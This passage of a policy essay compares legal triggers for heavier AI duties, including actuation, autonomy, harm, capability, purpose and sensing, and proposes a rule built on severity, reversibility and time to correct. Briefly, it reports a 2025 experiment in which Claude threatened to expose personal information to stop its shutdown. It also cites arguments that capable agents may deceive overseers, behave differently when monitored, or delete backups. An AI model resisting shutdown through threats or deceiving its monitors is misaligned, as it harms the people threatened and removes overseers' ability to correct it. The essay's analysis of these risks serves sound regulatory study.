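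Product liability law is clearer when drift causes physical harm. According to a recital in the Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The injured person does not have to explain how the AI works. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume one once the person shows that it is likely, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A court must also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that safety law requires to protect against the harm in question. None of this would help the applicants with career breaks, because the Directive does not compensate people for discrimination.

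## Where should the line be drawn?

Product safety, AI, data protection and policing law all apply to the system in the public square, but each imposes new duties at a different step.

| Version | Product safety law | EU AI Act | Data protection law | Law on police searches, privacy and force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Records sound and video | Not machinery | Probably not an AI system | Main duties begin | Prolonged or intrusive watching may need a warrant or other legal basis |
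| 2. Alerts an operator to a gunshot | No change | AI system, but not high-risk | Little change | No change |
| 3. Proposes a drone launch | Aviation law covers the drone | High-risk if the launch counts as emergency dispatch | New footage to justify and assess | Aerial footage may raise new privacy questions |
| 4. Launches the drone itself | No change | No change | Little change | No change while the drone only watches |
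| 5. Also locks doors or blocks a path | Machinery law covers powered doors | No further listed use | Limits on automated decisions if the system picks out a person | Rules on seizure and liberty apply |

Removing the operator's approval, the step from version 3 to version 4, does not put the system in a new category under any of these laws. At most, a system that is already high-risk under the AI Act may need a fresh assessment. Even version 5, which confines people, has no specific category in the Act.

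A legislator who wanted to close these gaps could draw a line in at least six places. Four cases help to compare them:

- A comfort thermostat learns when a household is at home and adjusts the heating. Its mistakes leave people cold or raise their bills, so it should have light duties.
- Live face recognition lets the police identify people in a crowd. It should have heavy duties even though it moves nothing.
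- A software agent edits documents, and its user can undo everything it does. It should have light duties.
- A police drone aims a weapon by itself but fires only when an officer approves. It should have heavy duties.

The third case needs a strict definition of "undo". *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. An agent limited to changes that meet these conditions can rewrite a private file but cannot send an email.

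### When a system can change the world at all

The simplest place to draw the line is at actuation. An inspector can look for motors, or read the list of tools an agent may use, without relying on the provider's account of the system's purpose. *Mind The Gap* partly supports this approach by treating agentic action as a break in a system's architecture rather than as one more degree of autonomy.

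*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers a more careful way to measure the ability to act. It rates autonomy from A.0 to A.5, on a scale adapted from the levels of driving automation, and separately rates "efficacy", an agent's power to affect its environment. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model with access to tools, both get A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo can change only a game, so its efficacy is E.1, while Claude's is E.3.

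The efficacy rating depends on a system's impact and the environment it acts in. A system that only observes is always rated E.0. An agent with constrained impact is rated E.1 if it acts in a simulation, E.2 if it affects the real world only through people, and E.3 if it acts on the physical world directly. Intermediate impact raises these ratings by one level and comprehensive impact by two, so the maximum is E.5.

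The thermostat makes small, local changes to a physical environment, so on this grid it would get E.3, the same as Claude with its tools. Face recognition that only observes would get E.0. A law meant to direct heavy duties at serious harm should rank face recognition above the thermostat.

Face recognition arguably has an effect through the officers who see its matches. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated ChatGPT-3.5 E.2 on similar grounds, because its answers influence people even though it could only write text. But if influence through people counts, almost any sensor with a screen has some efficacy, and the line between sensing and acting disappears. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as a rough guide and suggest that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility could improve it.

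Actuation is also hard to define in software. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older AI model under several rules for when an agent must ask permission. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that required permission for any change would have covered 18 of those actions. The other 11 were covered only if the rule treated web retrieval as a way for data to leak. A request for a web page can send private information to whoever runs the site, even though it looks like reading.

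A legislator could exempt trivial actions so that the law doesn't cover thermostats. Spain's "rule of 2" is narrower still, restricting automatic action only when an agent also has unchecked input and access to sensitive information. Both are improvements, but someone has to decide which actions are trivial by judging their potential for harm.

### When nobody can correct it in time

Another option is to start the heavier duties when no person can correct the system before it does harm. Car makers already work this way under ISO 26262, which leads to a stricter safety level once the driver stops watching. This would give legal effect to the step from version 3 to version 4, which currently has none.

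Feng and colleagues offer a possible scale based on the user's role. The user is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test each agent and certify the highest level at which it may run. If the developer gave the agent a new tool, the certificate would lapse until the body had reviewed the change. This scheme would cover added actuation as well as added autonomy, while most of the laws in the table do not cover both.

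*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a ban on fully autonomous agents, which it defines as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed product claims, news and research on fourteen values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people rise as users give up control. Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could offset human error or help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that systems that leave humans some control could be used to pursue those benefits.

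Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence for human control, but only by people who have independent information and time to use it.

The general claim about autonomy has weaker support. The review identifies ways harm could grow but does not measure how often it does, and the insulin trial found that patients did better when software took over one of their tasks. The proposed ban also depends heavily on what counts as a predefined constraint. Coding agents already write and run new programs. If running those programs on an isolated computer is enough of a constraint, the ban covers few coding agents. Otherwise, it covers many useful ones.

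The bigger difficulty for any such rule is that people who could correct a machine often don't, partly because of automation bias. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and point out that an agent needing only a simple approval may be about as risky as one needing none. Under a naive version of the rule, the police weapon would be subject to light duties because an officer approves each shot.

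A stricter version would ask what someone can do once the error is apparent. Nobody can recall a bullet, so the weapon would stay in the heavy category. But the rule would still be too broad, because it would also cover a harmless thermostat that makes an error while the household is asleep and cannot correct it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems that run with almost full autonomy but can only read external sources, and many of those will be harmless too. The time available for correction matters only when the error could be serious.

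### When the likely harm passes a set level

Regulating harm directly may therefore seem better. Much product safety law already does this, and it can cover systems that only sense. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's examples of safety components include AI that monitors gas concentrations in explosive environments. People may die if such a monitor misses a leak, even though it doesn't move anything.

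"Likely harm" still needs a definition, because the result depends on how long a system runs. Suppose that an agent makes a harmful mistake once in every 1,000 steps, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one such mistake in a run of *n* steps is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 5% over 50 steps and about 39% over 500. If a person reliably checks the work every 50 steps, the agent may stay below a threshold that it would exceed if it ran for 500 without a check. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats autonomy as the number of steps between human checkpoints. On this view, autonomy is one input to a calculation of harm, and a law does not need a separate trigger for it.

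A test based on error rates is hard to apply reliably because nobody knows a new system's rate with much confidence, and the company that estimates it has a reason to choose a low figure. The European Union has partly avoided this problem. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators and the Commission assessed risk in the abstract and set the levels themselves, although providers still have to assess the details. A fixed list is more predictable than an estimate for each product, but it omits harms that nobody considered when writing it, such as automatic confinement.

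*Beyond Tools and Persons* makes a different criticism, that a robot that comforts a grieving child and an algorithm that recommends videos can both count as "limited risk", although they need very different governance. This is a fair criticism of a law that counts only physical injury, but it is less persuasive against using harm as a trigger, because a legislator can include psychological harm and dependence. The Commission's draft guidelines already count some psychological trauma as harm to health.

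A harm rule would impose light duties for the thermostat and the agent whose actions can be undone, and heavy duties for the weapon. It would impose heavy duties for face recognition only if the law treats an intrusion on privacy as a harm in itself. If the law counts only harms such as wrongful arrest, it will underestimate the system's effect on everyone else in the crowd.

### When its capabilities pass a set level

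A company cannot avoid a capability threshold by changing a product description. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, make the strongest case for such a threshold. Their concern is agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Training such an agent to maximise a reward that people can withhold gives it an incentive to stop them, by deception if necessary. Cohen and colleagues expect tests would probably miss this tendency. They conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

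Later experiments offer some support for this argument. Gardhouse and colleagues describe one from 2025 in which Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to a simulated company's email. Claude threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless managers cancelled their plan to shut it down. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research indicating that agents may behave differently when they expect to be monitored. The email experiment counts somewhat against the claim that testing will fail, because the test revealed the behaviour. But a more capable agent might conceal it better, so the argument remains serious.

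It also casts doubt on light duties for the agent whose actions can be undone. Saved copies protect a user from an agent that makes mistakes, but much less from one that can find and delete the copies.

The practical problem is choosing what to measure. The EU presumes systemic risk based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the capabilities of powerful systems now also depend on the software and hardware connected to a model and the computing power used to run it, so a threshold based on the model alone may soon be out of date. *Position* (2025) proposes that regulators look instead at the sequences of actions an agent carries out autonomously. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest comparing the tasks an agent can reliably complete with the time or number of steps people need for them. A law could then set its threshold at, for example, tasks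 that take a skilled person a month. This would address Cohen and colleagues' concerns more directly than a threshold based on training computation, but regulators would need good tests and would have to repeat them when developers added tools.

California and New York have passed laws that avoid part of this problem by basing heavier duties on the developer's characteristics. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that because such laws apply to large developers, they may miss highly capable agents from small companies.

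Capability is a poor guide to the more ordinary cases. Software that recognises faces or aims a weapon can be narrow and still do great harm, so a threshold for general planning ability would miss both. The document-editing agent could exceed that threshold only because it runs on a leading model. It makes more sense to base the model developer's duties on capability and have separate rules for particular systems. The EU's rules on models with systemic risk already roughly follow this pattern.

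### Only when the purpose changes

Perhaps no new category is needed. The AI Act already imposes heavy duties on an assistant intended to rank job applicants, and a defender of the Act could say that adding a "send" button should make no difference. Nannini and colleagues point out that legislators chose a functional, technology-neutral definition of AI so they would not have to rewrite it whenever designs changed. Classifying systems by purpose also works fairly well on the test cases. Face recognition for the police is a listed use, while heating a home for comfort and correcting documents are not.

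Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent often becomes riskier when it gains new abilities or enters a new setting, changes that may have little to do with its stated purpose. They write that "heightened risks are not met with heightened regulatory obligations." The building firm's assistant is one example, once it gains access to a bank account. Version 4 is another, because the launch software has the same purpose whether or not an operator approves each flight.

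Regulators can answer part of the objection by reading purpose broadly, as the European Commission's draft guidelines do, and by adding new uses to the list. These measures help against a company that conceals its purpose, but not when the purpose really has stayed the same. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary", so it has not ruled out a different approach.

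Arming a robot also raises the question of whose purpose should determine its legal category. The robot that killed the sniper in Dallas was made for bomb disposal, and officers armed it during a single standoff. A rule based on the manufacturer's purpose would have treated it as a bomb-disposal robot even after it was armed. A rule based on the user's purpose could cover the killing, but it would place more duties on customers. The Carnegie Endowment warns that regulating uses can discourage people from adopting AI by raising their compliance costs. That seems acceptable for an armed robot, but it may not be for a small firm's email assistant.

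### Already at sensing

For some systems, the main harm occurs before anyone decides how to use the information. The EFF gives the example of a police drone that flies to a report of vandalism and may film everyone it passes. Police in Chula Vista, California, launched the first such programme in 2018. A Wired investigation cited by the EFF found that roughly one in ten of its flights had no stated purpose, and that an average flight exposed nearly 5,000 residents to closer surveillance.

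Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grid cannot capture this harm because it measures what a system changes, not the information it obtains. An E.0 rating may accurately describe a camera's causal power, but it does not measure the camera's risk.

The argument against making sensing the trigger is that useful machines rely on sensors, from a thermostat's motion detector to the cameras that keep a delivery robot from hitting people. Police surveillance can have benefits too. Chula Vista's police say that drones let them avoid sending a patrol on 4,303 calls, and more than 20% of the flights were for welfare checks or mental health crises. The EFF replies that independent researchers need to evaluate those claims.

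A narrower rule would apply heavy duties only when a system identifies people, follows them over time or stores detailed records of their movements. Illinois has adopted similar limits for police drones. Police must generally delete footage within 24 hours and may use face recognition only in certain circumstances. The narrower rule would cover live face recognition but not the thermostat. It would add little control over the weapon, because limits on footage do not determine when an officer may fire.

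### How the six lines perform

| Where heavy duties begin | Thermostat | Live face recognition | Undoable agent | Approved weapon | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any actuation | Too strict | Too lenient | Too strict | Right | Let another company's product perform the action |
| No timely correction | Too strict when nobody is awake or at home | Depends on whether checking a match counts as correction | Right | Too lenient if approval counts | Add an approval button |
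| Likely harm | Right | Right if intrusion counts as harm | Right | Right | Underestimate the risk |
| Capability | Right | Too lenient | Too strict if it uses a leading model | Too lenient | Add tools after the test |
| Purpose | Right | Right | Right for ordinary editing | Right if the user's purpose counts | Reword the description |
| Any sensing | Too strict | Right | Too strict if it reads personal data | Strict, but about the wrong thing | Buy data that someone else collected |

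Actuation and sensing are the most over-inclusive triggers, because so many harmless devices act or sense. Capability misses the most cases here, although it is the only trigger designed for the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe. Purpose is probably the easiest to evade, since a company can simply reword its brochure. Autonomy is nearly as easy to evade by adding an approval button. Actuation is harder to hide within one product but easy to split between two, so a law that relied on it would need to treat linked systems as one.

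### Combining severity, reversibility and time to correct

Harm performs best in the table, but "likely harm" is difficult to estimate as a single figure. A combined rule would replace it with three questions about the most serious harm a system could foreseeably cause:

- How severe would the harm be, including harm to privacy and liberty?
- Could someone fully restore the position of the people affected?
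- If something went wrong, could someone reliably notice and stop it before the harm was complete?

Heavy duties would apply when the harm is severe, unless someone can undo it or reliably stop it in time. The legislator would still have to define "severe", but the provider would no longer have to estimate the probability of every accident.

The thermostat passes the severity test, and the document-editing agent passes the reversibility test. Face recognition and the weapon fail all three tests. An officer's approval would still be a useful safeguard for the weapon, but it would not move the weapon to a lighter category, because nobody can undo a shot.

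A pure harm rule would give the same results if it counted intrusion, so these four cases do not justify the extra questions by themselves. The questions are more useful in closer cases, where a designer can change the answer. The time available for correction is:

time left = time until the harm is complete − time to notice − time to intervene

With 20 alerts an hour and 90-second checks, the operator in the square finishes checking an alert 2 minutes 15 seconds after it arrives, on average. If a drone needs four minutes to arrive, version 4 can launch it at once, and the operator can still turn it back with an average of 1 minute 45 seconds to spare. Until the operator finishes the check, the drone could use its camera only as needed to fly safely. This keeps the human check without delaying the drone, so version 4 need not be worse than version 3.

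The doors in version 5 are different because someone shut in with a gunman may have less than a minute to escape. An operator who needs 2 minutes 15 seconds would then be at least 75 seconds too late. The doors would need heavy legal duties unless people inside could always open them. These waits for an operator are averages, and a regulator should use the slower cases because alerts are likely to arrive together in an emergency.

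### Can anyone measure reversibility?

Several proposals from 2026 use similar factors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* sorts agents by their autonomy, the reversibility of their actions and how far a failure could reach. It argues that detecting and reversing errors is not enough when a harm is both irreversible and larger than an organisation is willing to accept. The organisation must then prevent the agent from taking the action on its own, either by withholding permission or by sending the action through a separate process with its own authorisation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that actions which are harder to repair justify more evidence and independent review beforehand. It also warns that restoring a local file does not withdraw a published release.

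Waghmare and Sufi show how difficult the classification can be. They sorted 536 software tools into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for the least reversible actions, including disclosure to outsiders. Their draft put 31 tools in R1, the class for changes that a user can restore exactly. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools, including all 31, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only two tools were in R1 after the review. The new ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for six. One partly automated review cannot settle which ratings are correct, but it suggests that claims of complete reversibility deserve suspicion.

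In their experiments, an agent edited a file, a colleague added a paragraph, and someone then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This returned the file exactly to its earlier state but erased the colleague's work. Merging the two versions preserved the new paragraph when the edits were in separate places, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. A provider that claims its agent's actions are reversible should therefore have to demonstrate recovery after other people have continued working.

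Waghmare and Sufi also put every unrecognised action in R4 by default. The same presumption in law would make the combined rule harder to evade, because a provider would gain nothing by leaving an action undescribed. It would also burden small companies, which may lack the staff to test each tool. Regulators could reduce that burden by publishing ratings for common actions, such as sending an email or moving money between a customer's own accounts.

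Small harms can also accumulate. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military agents, would score each action from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible) and require a human to reauthorise the agent once the total reached a set budget. With a budget of 1, an agent could send 20 emails scored at 0.05 each before needing reauthorisation. In the proposal's example, transmitting authorisation to release a weapon scores 1, so simply adding the scores would absurdly equate 20 emails with one weapons release. A budget can limit repeated minor actions, but the law still has to assess severity separately.

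Time to correct is least helpful for harms that develop slowly. If people gradually stop attending protests because cameras might identify them, there is no single error that an operator could notice and reverse. The combined rule can still put such a system in the heavy category, but only if the legislator has already decided that this kind of surveillance is a severe harm.
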